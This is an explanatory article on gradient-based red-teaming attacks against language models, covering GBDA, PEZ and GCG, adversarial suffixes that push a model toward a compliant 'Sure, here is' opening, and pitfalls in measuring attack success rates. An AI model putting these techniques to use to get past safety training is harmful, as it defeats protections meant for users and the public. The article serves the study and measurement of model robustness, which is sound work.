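# PEZ, GBDA and other automated attacks for red-teaming language models

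## What a red-teaming attack tries to do and how its success is measured

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find prompts that make it produce what its developers trained it to refuse. People can search for these prompts by hand or have a program do it. Researchers have used GBDA (2021) and PEZ (2023) for automated red-teaming. Both choose the words of a prompt using the model's gradients, which measure how its output would change if its input changed slightly. Other methods swap words one at a time or have a second language model write the prompts.

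### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta that many red-teaming studies attack, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model stores an embedding for each token, a vector of typically several thousand numbers, and all its computation on a text starts from these embeddings. It then outputs an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of the probability that the token comes next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

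After a first round of training on huge amounts of text, a model can continue almost any text, including harmful material. Developers then add safety training, usually through fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human ratings of answers, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). The model then often refuses harmful requests, because openings such as "I can't help with that" have become very likely and openings such as "Sure, here is" very unlikely. The probability of a compliant opening is still above zero, however, and the model may well retain the knowledge behind the harmful answer. An attack looks for extra text that raises that probability again.

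Developers have good reason to run such attacks themselves, because they cannot prove that their defenses work. Cryptographers can prove that some ciphers are secure under stated conditions, but NIST notes that no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers therefore adopt defenses that seem to work, and the next attack may show that they don't. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defenses, describes red-teaming as a way for companies to find and fix weaknesses before release, and argues that human testers cannot cover the range of situations a deployed model will meet. Developers can also use automated attacks for adversarial training, in which they train a model on attacks against it until it resists them.

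### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and can therefore compute gradients. NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, but GBDA, PEZ and similar attacks need only the weights. Outsiders rarely have the weights of a commercial model, but researchers still study white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Developers already have the weights of their own models, and anyone can get them when a model is released for download.

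A black-box attacker sends prompts and reads the answers, like any customer. Some services also return token probabilities, which give the attacker more detailed feedback than the text alone. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the prompt on a model whose weights are available and then sends it to one whose weights are not. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) optimized two prompts on Vicuna, an open chat model, and tried them on commercial systems with 388 harmful requests. The better prompt succeeded on 34.3% of the requests against GPT-3.5 and on none against Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspect that the prompts transferred to GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If they are right,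 a transfer rate partly measures how similar the two models are and should not be compared directly with a white-box rate.

### The target string

A gradient method needs a number to reduce. One could ask for the probability of a particular harmful text, but Zou and colleagues give two reasons against it: many different texts would answer the request equally well, some of them likelier than the one the attacker happened to pick, and a fixed text is of no use for the next request. They ask for a compliant opening instead, a target string of the form "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The attack leaves the request as it stands and appends an adversarial suffix x, a run of tokens chosen to minimize

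L(x) = −log p(target string | request + x)

The probability of the target string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. L is therefore a sum with one term per token, and a smaller L means the target string is more likely.

Suppose a bakery has trained a model never to reveal its scone recipe, and the first three tokens of the attack's target are "Sure", a comma and "here". Given the plain request, the model assigns them probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.008, so the loss L over these three tokens is about 4.8 (using natural logarithms). If adding a suffix raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the product rises to about 0.49 and L falls to about 0.7. The first token accounts for 3.9 of the original 4.8, because the other two are already fairly likely once the model has written "Sure".

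The attacker hopes that the harmful content will follow the compliant opening. Zou and colleagues describe this opening as switching the model into a "mode" in which it goes on to produce the content. Good results support this intuition, but the loss measures only the opening, so it can fall even when the attack fails. For example, they note that a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would make "Sure" likely without making the harmful answer likely. To guard against this, they repeat the request inside the target string.

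It is a partial guard. *AdvPrefix* (2024), which proposes a different choice of opening, reports that attacks using the usual target succeeded around 10% of the time on three newer models, even when the attacker could use a longer suffix. Many of the answers were incomplete or did not do what was requested. Changing the objective to a single better opening raised success from 39% to 73% on Llama-2 and from 70% to 80% on Llama-3, so a good part of the failure came from the target rather than the search.

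Lowering the loss further can even make an attack less successful. In the transfer experiments of Zou and colleagues, success against the commercial models rose during the first half of the optimization, then declined while the loss on the source models kept falling slowly, which looks like overfitting to those models. *AmpleGCG* (2024) makes a related objection to keeping only the suffix with the lowest loss, since this discards many others found during the optimization that would also have worked.

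### Why the search is hard

Zou and colleagues gave every method in their comparison 20 suffix tokens. With 32,000 choices at each position, there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. A computer that tested a billion suffixes every second would test about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. Improving a suffix one token at a time means choosing among about 640,000 possible changes at each step (20 positions with 31,999 alternatives each). Comparing them exactly would require running the model on every one, which Zou and colleagues rule out as infeasible.

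Image classifiers are easier to attack this way, because changing a pixel's brightness slightly still leaves a valid image. The attacker computes the gradient, moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The same calculation works on a token's embedding, which is also a list of numbers, but the resulting vector may not match any token. Suppose a vocabulary has two-number embeddings, with "tea" at (1, 0) and "ink" at (0, 1). If the suffix contains "tea" and a gradient step moves its vector to (0.8, 0.3), the nearest token is still "tea", so rounding to a real token undoes the step. Switching to "ink" instead might not lower the loss, because a gradient describes the loss only close to the current point and "ink" is far away.

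An attacker with the weights could skip the rounding and feed the free vectors directly to the model. Researchers call this input a soft prompt, and one made of real tokens a hard prompt. Users can't type a soft prompt into a chat window, so testing what they might do requires converting it to text. This conversion usually increases the loss, by an amount called the discretization gap.

### Counting successes

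Suppose the search is over and the attacker has N test cases, complete prompts aimed at one behavior y, the specified harmful output. Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate, or ASR, as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

xᵢ is now a whole test case, not just a suffix, and f(xᵢ) is the target model's answer to it. The judge c is a classifier or a person that returns 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. Studies usually average the result over many behaviors and report it as a percentage.

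An ASR means little without the success rate for the direct request, which asks for the same behaviors with no attack. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 behaviors, with one test case each. If the model refuses all 100 direct requests, the attack has broken 30 refusals. If 28 direct requests already succeed, the attack has a net gain of two. It may have turned two refusals into answers, or it may have turned ten refusals into answers and eight answers into refusals, since odd suffixes sometimes disrupt a model's output. A gain of two could also easily be chance, because a measured 30% over 100 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 40%.

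Direct requests do succeed that often in published work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an earlier study with 160 supposedly harmful prompts, where asking directly succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B. The rates were high because many of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and not because the models were especially unsafe. Zou and colleagues' requests look better chosen by this test, since asking directly succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 8.0% on GPT-4 and never on the Claude models.

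The number of attempts matters at least as much. If a model complies with a request once in a hundred tries, an attacker who samples 392 answers and keeps the best has a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison that used this number of answers. One team reported 89% success for its own method, which sampled answers under many different settings, and 31% for the token-swap method GCG. The team counted the best of 392 answers per request for its own method but allowed GCG only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then tried plain repetition. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 prompts unaltered, 50 times each, with the randomness of sampling set high, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 elaborate attacks in the earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two experiments used different judges,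 so the five-point difference is weak evidence either way, but any attack that gets many attempts should beat a direct request that gets equally many.

The ASR also depends on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, which Llama-2 and Llama-3 models had produced under GCG. The ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. A human annotator, working from a written guideline, found nearly equal rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. HarmBench's classifier rated Llama-2 as the more vulnerable of the two, while OpenAI's moderation tool ranked them the other way round, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

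Judgments of whether an attack succeeded differ partly because of errors and partly because of disagreement about what to count as success. A judge that searches for refusal phrases counts any answer without one as a success. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that answered a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. The model did not refuse, but it is hard to see whom the answer could harm. HarmBench's rule falls between counting every non-refusal and counting only harmful answers. It counts a clear attempt at the behavior, even an incompetent one.

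Overall accuracy does not settle whether a judge is fair to two models. If α is the true success rate, the expected ASR is

(share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both actually comply half the time and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured compliance rates are 60% and 46%, purely because the judge tends to flag too many answers from one model and miss too many from the other. Differences of this size in a results table are therefore suspect, while large ones are safer to trust. In the study by Wan and colleagues, for example, GCG scored lower with all eight judges than a technique that disables refusal inside the model, by 58 to 91 points.

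The automated attacks that researchers compare by ASR fall into a few families. GBDA and PEZ are relaxed-gradient methods. They replace the choice among tokens with continuous quantities and adjust those by gradient descent, but differ in how they get back to real tokens. Token-swap methods, of which UAT, AutoPrompt and GCG are the best known, keep a real prompt throughout and use the gradient to help choose which token to swap. Few-shot and persona attacks need no gradient. Few-shot attacks show worked examples either to an attacker model that writes new prompts or to the target model itself. Persona attacks ask the target model to answer as a character who would not refuse.

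## How GBDA optimizes a probability distribution over tokens

GBDA, short for Gradient-based Distributional Attack, avoids the rounding problem by adjusting probabilities instead of embeddings. It gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position of the text. A gradient step can then raise the probability of "ink" from 24% to 28% without immediately replacing "tea", and many such steps can eventually replace "tea" with "ink".

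*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA as a way to attack classifiers, models that give a text one label from a short list, such as the topic of a news article. The attacker starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly and changes a few words until the label is wrong. The changes have to preserve the meaning, so that a human reader would still give the original label. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already attacked older kinds of text classifier in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*. Guo and colleagues present GBDA as the first general-purpose gradient-based attack on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

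### From scores to a blended prompt

GBDA keeps its current solution in a matrix Θ, with one row for each of the n positions in the text and one column for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The entries are scores and can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities:

πᵢⱼ = exp(Θᵢⱼ) / Σᵥ exp(Θᵢᵥ)

Drawing one token from each row independently produces a complete text. The attacker looks for a Θ whose texts have a low average loss. Gradient descent can't work on the drawn texts directly, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the drawn token unchanged and occasionally replaces it with another. GBDA therefore feeds the model a blend of tokens during optimization.

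Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with "tea" at (1, 0) and "ink" at (0, 1) as before, and "jam" at (1, 1). At one position their scores are 2, 1 and 0, so their softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. GBDA adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score. (A computer can generate one as −log(−log u), with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1.) With Gumbel noise, picking the token with the highest noisy score is exactly equivalent to drawing a token according to the softmax probabilities. If the noise is −0.3, 1.2 and 0.4, the noisy scores are 1.7, 2.2 and 0.4, so this draw picks "ink" even though "tea" had the higher original score.

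Taking the highest score is still a jump from one token to another, so GBDA replaces it with a second softmax. The result is the Gumbel-softmax formula, in which g is the noise and T is a positive number called the temperature:

qᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

The weights q add up to 1 at each position. With the noisy scores above and T = 1, they are 0.34 for "tea", 0.56 for "ink" and 0.09 for "jam". With T = 0.1, "ink" gets 0.99. The model then receives the weighted average of the token embeddings:

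e(qᵢ) = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ e(j)

At T = 1 this average is (0.44, 0.66), which is not the embedding of any token. At T = 0.1 it is about (0.01, 0.99), which is close to the embedding of "ink". The model can process such an average just as it processes the embedding of a single token.

### The gradient step

With the noise held fixed, the loss is a smooth function of Θ. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the averaged embedding at position i, and let aⱼ be the dot product of G with the embedding of token j. The chain rule gives

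∂L/∂Θᵢⱼ = (1/T) · qᵢⱼ · (aⱼ − Σᵥ qᵢᵥ aᵥ)

A negative aⱼ means moving toward token j should lower the loss. The step raises token j's score if aⱼ is below the weighted average and lowers it if aⱼ is above. Suppose G is (1, −0.5) in the example at T = 1. Then aⱼ is 1 for "tea", −0.5 for "ink" and 0.5 for "jam", with a weighted average of 0.11. The gradients are 0.31, −0.34 and 0.04. A step of size 0.3 against the gradient changes the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to about 1.91, 1.10 and −0.01, which raises the softmax probability of "ink" from 24% to 28%. GBDA doesn't round the result, so the next step can build on the change.

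Because of the factor qᵢⱼ, a token with almost no weight also gets almost no gradient. This matters because Guo and colleagues start from the original text, setting the score of each original token to 12 or 15 and all other scores to zero. In a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, roughly the size of BERT's, a score of 15 gives the original token a probability of 99% and a score of 12 gives it 84%, with the other tokens sharing the rest.

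Rival tokens can still catch up because the optimizer is Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each entry's step by the recent size of its gradients. If a small gradient keeps pointing the same way, Adam moves the score by roughly the learning rate at every step. With a learning rate of 0.3, a rival's score could climb from 0 to 15 in about 50 steps. Guo and colleagues run 100 steps, averaging the loss at each one over ten blends with different noise.

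### The discretization gap

A blend of token embeddings can reach a lower loss than any real token. For example, a vocabulary might have two tokens with embeddings −1 and +1, and the loss might be e², where e is the embedding the model receives. An even mixture has embedding 0 and loss 0, while each real token has loss 1. A user can't type the mixture, and replacing it with a real token raises the loss by 1. This increase is called the discretization gap. The even mixture also gives no reason to prefer one token over the other.

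This calculation left out the Gumbel noise, which makes most mixtures uneven. If the two scores are equal and T = 1, the noise makes the weight on +1 uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average of e² is then 1/3, and the gap shrinks to 2/3. At T = 0.1, one token usually gets nearly all the weight, so the average loss rises to about 0.90 and the gap falls to 0.10, which makes the relaxed loss a better estimate of what real tokens can achieve.

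The noise can change which solution has the lower loss. For example, a third token with embedding 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25. Without noise, the even mixture of −1 and +1 does better, with a loss of 0. With noise at T = 1, that mixture's loss averages 1/3, so a solution that puts nearly all its weight on the third token does better.

It might seem best to use a very low temperature from the start, but then the gradients become erratic. In the case with two tokens, let s be the difference between their noisy scores. The loss is tanh²(s/2T), and its gradient with respect to the difference in scores is

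tanh(s/2T) · (1 − tanh²(s/2T)) / T

If the noisy scores are 1 apart, the gradient is 0.36 at T = 1 but only 0.002 at T = 0.1. If they are 0.1 apart, the gradient is 0.05 at T = 1 and 3.6 at T = 0.1. At the low temperature, most draws therefore contribute almost nothing, while an occasional near-tie contributes a lot. When the underlying scores are equal, the gradient averages zero at both temperatures, but its standard deviation across draws is 0.28 at T = 1 and 1.15 at T = 0.1. Matching the precision at T = 1 would require averaging over about 17 times as many draws at T = 0.1, each with its own run of the model.

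One could start with a high temperature and lower it gradually. Guo and colleagues note that the blends approach real tokens as T goes to zero, but their released code keeps T fixed. Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py* calls the standard Gumbel-softmax function with its default temperature of 1 at every step. The gap can also shrink at a fixed temperature if the optimizer pushes one token's score far above the others. With a lead of 15 over a single alternative, the noise almost never matters and the blend is practically a real token. The relaxed loss does not guarantee that the scores will separate like this, and in the example with two tokens it pulls them together.

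### The three terms of the loss

In the attack on classifiers, x is the original text and y its correct label. Guo and colleagues minimize

L(Θ) = E[ℓ(e(q), y) + λ_lm · NLL(q) + λ_sim · ρ(x, q)]

E stands for the average over the Gumbel noise, and the two λs are weights chosen by the attacker.

The adversarial loss ℓ pushes the classifier toward a wrong label. A classifier computes a score φ for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Guo and colleagues use the margin loss

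ℓ = max(φ(y) − highest φ of any other label + κ, 0)

Suppose an article's correct label is "World", with a score of 6, and "Business" comes second with 2. With κ = 5, the loss is 6 − 2 + 5 = 9. It reaches zero once some wrong label leads "World" by 5. This margin is a sensible precaution because a smaller lead, though enough to fool the classifier, might vanish when real tokens replace the blends. Once the loss is zero, this term stops affecting the text, and the other two can move it back toward natural wording.

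NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how unlikely the text is according to a separate language model. Ordinarily it adds up −log p for each token given the tokens before it. For a blend, GBDA averages −log p over the vocabulary using the weights q:

NLL(q) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ log p(j | blended tokens before i)

Blends that consist of single tokens give the usual value. The language model has to share the target's vocabulary, because column j of Θ must represent the same token in both. BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, does not predict text from left to right, so Guo and colleagues trained a separate left-to-right model with BERT's vocabulary. Without the fluency term, GBDA still fooled the classifier in their examples, but it joined word fragments together and put nonsense words into news reports.

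The last term penalizes changes in meaning. It uses BERTScore, which compares texts through the vectors that a language model computes for tokens in context. These vectors differ from the fixed embeddings at the input, since a word such as "bank" gets different vectors in different sentences. For each token of the original text, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the new text and then takes a weighted average:

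R = Σᵢ wᵢ · maxⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ), and ρ = 1 − R

uᵢ and vⱼ are the context vectors of the two texts, and the weights wᵢ, which add up to 1, are larger for rare words. If an original text had two tokens with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their best matches had similarities of 0.9 and 1, then R would be 0.92 and ρ only 0.08. Such small values help explain why λ_sim has to be large. Guo and colleagues try values between 20 and 200, while the weight on fluency is 1.

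High similarity does not guarantee the same meaning. In one of Guo and colleagues' successful examples, the classifier has to decide whether a statement about pesticide limits follows from another or contradicts it. GBDA replaces "no" with "varying", and the classifier's answer changes from contradiction to entailment. Guo and colleagues point out that such replacements usually keep the part of speech, but this one also removes the negation, so a careful human reader might well change the answer too.

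### Drawing real text

After the optimization, the attacker draws real tokens from the probabilities in Θ and tests each resulting text on the classifier, stopping at the first success. Guo and colleagues allow up to 100 draws per original text. They expect some draws to fail even when the optimization succeeds, because the relaxed loss only approximates the loss on real tokens.

Drawing each token independently causes another problem. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" would both work, and each position has an even chance of taking its word from either name. Half of the draws will then be "New Angeles" or "Los York". The fluency term discourages such combinations during optimization, but Θ cannot represent the rule that "York" should appear only after "New".

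Converting a sampled text to a string and back can also change its tokens. Guo and colleagues give the example of "jui" followed by "cy", which form the string "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that string into "juic" and "y". They report a token error rate of around 2% and say the attacks usually survive. Their accuracy figures already account for these errors because they re-tokenized every sampled text before testing it.

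### How well it worked on classifiers

Guo and colleagues used GBDA to attack three models, BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and the multilingual model XLM, on 1,000 test texts per task. The tasks included sorting news articles by topic (AG News), telling positive reviews from negative ones (Yelp and IMDB), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The attack brought accuracy below 10% in most cases. On AG News, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 3.5% in the published version of the paper, while the preprint gave 2.5%. By the published figures, GBDA changed about 96% of BERT's correct answers into wrong ones.

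The attacker can also try the drawn texts on another model, which is called a transfer attack. Guo and colleagues optimized Θ on GPT-2, then drew up to 1,000 texts for each original and sent them to BERT until one succeeded. This required only BERT's labels, whereas the rival methods also used its numerical confidence. One rival, BERT-Attack, uses BERT to suggest replacement words and tests them on the target. The table compares GBDA with BERT-Attack and gives the average number of queries to the target in brackets. The MNLI figures are for changes to the second sentence of each pair.

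| Task | BERT's accuracy with no attack | After GBDA transferred from GPT-2 | After BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 8.8% (107) | 10.6% (213) |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 2.6% (43) | 5.1% (273) |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 8.5% (116) | 11.4% (454) |
| MNLI, matched test set | 84.6% | 2.3% (37) | 7.9% (19) |

GBDA lowered BERT's accuracy more than BERT-Attack did on all four tasks and kept the texts more similar to the originals. It needed fewer queries on some tasks, but on MNLI BERT-Attack needed about half as many. These counts exclude the work on GPT-2, where the attacker first ran 100 optimization steps with ten blends each for every text. That work takes computation but no queries to the target, which matters if the target's owner limits or monitors access. In the white-box setting, Guo and colleagues measured about 20 seconds per text in total, similar to BERT-Attack.

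On Yelp and MNLI, the transfer attack lowered BERT's accuracy further than the white-box attack, which left it at 4.4% and 5.5%. But the transfer attack could use 1,000 draws per text and the white-box attack only 100, so this result doesn't show that GPT-2's gradients are better for attacking BERT than BERT's own.

Guo and colleagues tested three other classifiers on texts sampled from the same distributions, which had been optimized against GPT-2. On IMDB, for instance, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 17.4% for RoBERTa and from 93.8% to 12.1% for XLNet. They conclude that Θ captures failures common to many transformers. Lowering the weight on similarity made the attack transfer more easily, so part of its strength came from being allowed to change the text more. The published version adds a human evaluation, in which GBDA's changes were about as hard to notice as those of earlier attacks.

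Guo and colleagues state two limitations of GBDA. It can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them, which may make its texts less natural. Θ is also far larger than the change it encodes. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, Θ contains three million scores, even if the final attack replaces only three words.

### Turning GBDA on a chat model

To attack a chat model, the red-teamer keeps the request fixed and optimizes a suffix after it. Θ then needs rows only for the suffix, which comes to 640,000 scores for a 20-token suffix on Llama 2. Facebook's GBDA code already fixes parts of a text by setting the gradient to zero there, for example on the first sentence of an MNLI pair when the attack is on the second. But a suffix has no original wording to start from, so the attacker has to choose the initial scores another way, for example at random.

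It also leaves the similarity term with nothing to compare. HarmBench notes that attacks on classifiers look for small changes that preserve meaning, whereas automated red-teaming allows any input that produces the harmful output. It describes its version of GBDA as a search for a suffix using the Gumbel-softmax distribution, adapted using insights from the work on GCG, and mentions neither a similarity term nor a fluency term. The description is only two sentences long, so the code may still include a fluency penalty, but keeping a similarity penalty would make little sense.

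Other accounts differ on the constraints. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) treats a reward for fluent suffixes as optional. An attacker might want one if the target has a filter that blocks gibberish. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) discusses GBDA for a 2023 competition whose entrants had to find hidden trigger phrases that made a language model produce given strings. It restates the full objective, including the similarity term, although someone looking for an unknown trigger has no original text to compare against. Dropping the constraints should, if anything, make the search easier, since more prompts become acceptable, yet GBDA has had far less success against chat models than against classifiers.

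The loss changes as well. In place of the margin between labels, the attacker minimizes the loss on the target string:

L(Θ) = E[−log p(target string | request + e(q))]

Only the suffix is a blend of tokens. The request and the target string consist of real tokens, and one run of the model gives the probability of every token in the target string. Getting a model to produce a target string is a more specific goal than getting a classifier to make a mistake, as GBDA does. AG News has four topics, so an attack succeeds if the classifier picks any of the three wrong ones. A ten-token target string requires ten particular tokens in a row, and even if each had a probability of 0.8, the model would produce the whole string only about 11% of the time.

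Testing the draws also takes more compute with a chat model than with a classifier. A classifier needs one run to label a draw, and a wrong label shows that the attack worked. For each draw, a chat model may have to generate several hundred tokens, one run at a time, before a judge can decide whether the answer shows the behavior. The attacker could rank the draws by their loss on the target string and test only the best few, but this ranking would ignore everything in the answer after its opening words.

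*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (2024) proposes a loss based on the model's response. A safety classifier scores the response, and the gradient passes back through the classifier and the language model to the prompt, with the weights of both held fixed. The method needs no target string, and one variant adds a "realism loss" to make the prompts more coherent. The method found more prompts that led to unsafe responses than a strong reinforcement learning attack did, and it also worked on a model fine-tuned to give safer answers. But the red-teamer now depends on the safety classifier during the search as well as afterwards, and a prompt can score well by exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

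## How PEZ takes gradients at the nearest real tokens

PEZ, short for Hard Prompts made EaZy, feeds the model only real tokens but keeps a separate vector for each position, where it adds up the gradient steps. In the earlier example, a step moved the vector for "tea" from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.3), and rounding to the nearest token undid the step. PEZ would keep (0.8, 0.3) while still feeding the model "tea". Two more steps of the same size would bring the vector to (0.4, 0.9), which is closest to "ink", so PEZ would then feed the model "ink" instead.

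*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ to discover useful prompts, not for attacks. Its target prompts make an image generator reproduce the content of a given picture, or make a language model better at classifying text. People mostly find such prompts by trial and error. Soft prompts are easier to optimize than text, but they work only on the model they were made for, since another model's embeddings can have a different length and meaning. Text prompts can be reused on other models, which is also why red-teamers are interested in a method for discovering them.

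### The algorithm

P is a list of vectors, one for each token of the prompt. Proj(P) replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding. PEZ starts from the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens and repeats three steps:

1. Project: P′ = Proj(P)
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the real tokens: g = ∇L(P′)
3. Apply it to the stored vectors: P ← P − γg

γ is the learning rate. After a set number of steps, PEZ projects P one last time and returns the tokens. Each step needs one forward and one backward run of the model, plus a search for the nearest tokens.

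There are two simpler ways to combine gradients with rounding. The first is to finish optimizing a soft prompt and then round it once, but Wen and colleagues note from earlier research that this badly degrades a well-trained soft prompt. The second is to round after every step and continue from the rounded prompt. Wen and colleagues compare PEZ with two methods that do this, FluentPrompt and a simplified version of AutoPrompt that they call AutoPrompt-SGD.

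Rounding after every step can keep a prompt stuck at its starting token. Suppose the prompt has one position, the vocabulary has two tokens with embeddings 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − e, where e is the embedding the model receives. The gradient is −1 everywhere, so with a learning rate of 0.15 each step adds 0.15. A method that starts at 0 and rounds after every step moves to 0.15 and returns to 0 each time. PEZ's stored vector goes to 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. After the fourth step the nearest token embedding is 1, and the loss drops from 1 to 0.

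A learning rate above 0.5 would also let the rounding method change tokens, but it would have to do so at every step or not at all. In their classification experiments, Wen and colleagues tried learning rates of 1, 3 and 10 for the two rounding methods and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for PEZ. They found that the rounding methods could stall without careful tuning and the learning rates that worked varied a lot between models.

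### The straight-through estimator

Applying the gradient to P is not ordinary gradient descent, because the loss depends on P only through the projection. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂P = ∂L/∂P′ · ∂P′/∂P

Moving the stored vector from 0.15 to 0.16 leaves the nearest token at 0, so ∂P′/∂P is zero there. It is zero everywhere else too, except at the halfway point between tokens, where P′ jumps, so the true gradient can't guide the updates. PEZ instead treats ∂P′/∂P as 1, as if the projection returned its input unchanged. Researchers call this the straight-through estimator, although Wen and colleagues don't use the name.

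The name comes from Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, who credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They were training networks in which some neurons output only 0 or 1. The estimator is biased, meaning that even its average differs from the true gradient. It has the right sign with a single layer of such neurons, but Bengio and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed with several layers. It still did well in their small experiment on recognizing handwritten digits, with a test error of 1.39%, against 1.87% to 1.96% for the three other methods they tried for training random on-off units. *MuProp* (2015) also says the estimator works well in practice, but reports significantly better results on some tasks with an unbiased alternative.

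PEZ's procedure most closely resembles a method for training networks with binary weights. If every weight is −1 or +1, many multiplications can be replaced with additions, which saves time and energy. But gradient descent makes small changes, and a weight limited to −1 and +1 can't change by a small amount. In *BinaryConnect*, Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015) computed the network's output and gradients with binary weights, then added the updates to a stored real-valued copy of each weight. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the binary network had a test error of 9.90%, against 10.64% for the same network with ordinary weights. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) kept the real-valued copies and made the neurons' outputs binary as well. PEZ applies the same update to the prompt instead of the model's weights, which stay fixed, and rounds to token embeddings instead of −1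 and +1.

Tom Goldstein, a co-author of PEZ, had earlier worked on the theory of these methods. *Training Quantized Nets* (Li, De and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, explains that rounding to the nearest value after every step can leave weights at their starting values forever, as in the toy case. It also analyzes stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. From 0.15 it would round up to 1 with a probability of 15%, so it would leave 0 after about seven steps on average. This avoids getting stuck, but lowering the learning rate only makes the random moves less frequent and doesn't help the method settle on good values. BinaryConnect, by contrast, concentrates on low-loss values as the learning rate falls.

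Wen and colleagues cite this research as their reason for keeping continuous vectors. They describe repeated projection as stochastic rounding, but choosing the nearest token every time is closer to what Li and colleagues call deterministic rounding, which can stall. FluentPrompt, however, adds random noise before it projects. Li and colleagues' convergence proofs assume a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and evenly spaced values to round to. A language model's loss is not convex and its token embeddings are not evenly spaced, so the proofs don't guarantee that PEZ will work.

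### Switching back and forth

In the toy case, the gradient step moved the vector to the right at both tokens. With a different loss, the direction may well reverse once PEZ switches tokens. Suppose the loss falls linearly from 0.8 at e = 0 to zero at e = 0.4, then rises linearly to 0.3 at e = 1. The gradient is −2 at token 0 and +0.5 at token 1. With a learning rate of 0.075, PEZ moves its vector 0.15 to the right whenever token 0 is nearest, and 0.0375 to the left whenever token 1 is nearest.

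The vector again reaches 0.60 after four steps. It then moves back through 0.5625 and 0.525 to 0.4875, where the nearest token is 0 again, and the next step takes it to 0.6375. From then on PEZ repeats a five-step cycle in which token 1 is nearest after four steps and token 0 after one.

This is still better than optimizing a soft prompt and rounding it once. The soft prompt would settle at 0.4, where the loss is zero, and round to token 0, where the loss is 0.8. PEZ finds token 1, with a loss of 0.3, because it takes its gradients at the tokens themselves. Wen and colleagues argue more generally that PEZ searches for places where real tokens have low loss, while rounding at the end relies on such tokens happening to lie near a good soft prompt.

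PEZ's last vector can still give the worse token. A run that stops after 7 or 12 steps returns token 0, although PEZ has already tried token 1 and measured its lower loss. PEZ also doesn't necessarily spend most of its steps at the better token. If the losses at the two tokens were swapped and the gradients stayed the same, it would still spend four steps in five at token 1, which would then be the worse choice. Saving the best prompt seen so far fixes this and adds almost no computation, because PEZ already runs the model on real tokens at every step.

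The published algorithm projects the last vector, but in their classification experiments Wen and colleagues used early stopping, checking the prompt every 100 steps on 5,000 held-out examples. A copy of the PEZ image code on Hugging Face creates variables for the best similarity and the best text before the optimization loop, which suggests that it also saves the best prompt.

Binary networks have the same problem. Courbariaux and colleagues found that some stored weights stayed near 0, where a small update can change the sign. Li and colleagues point out that rounded weights may never settle, even if the stored ones do.

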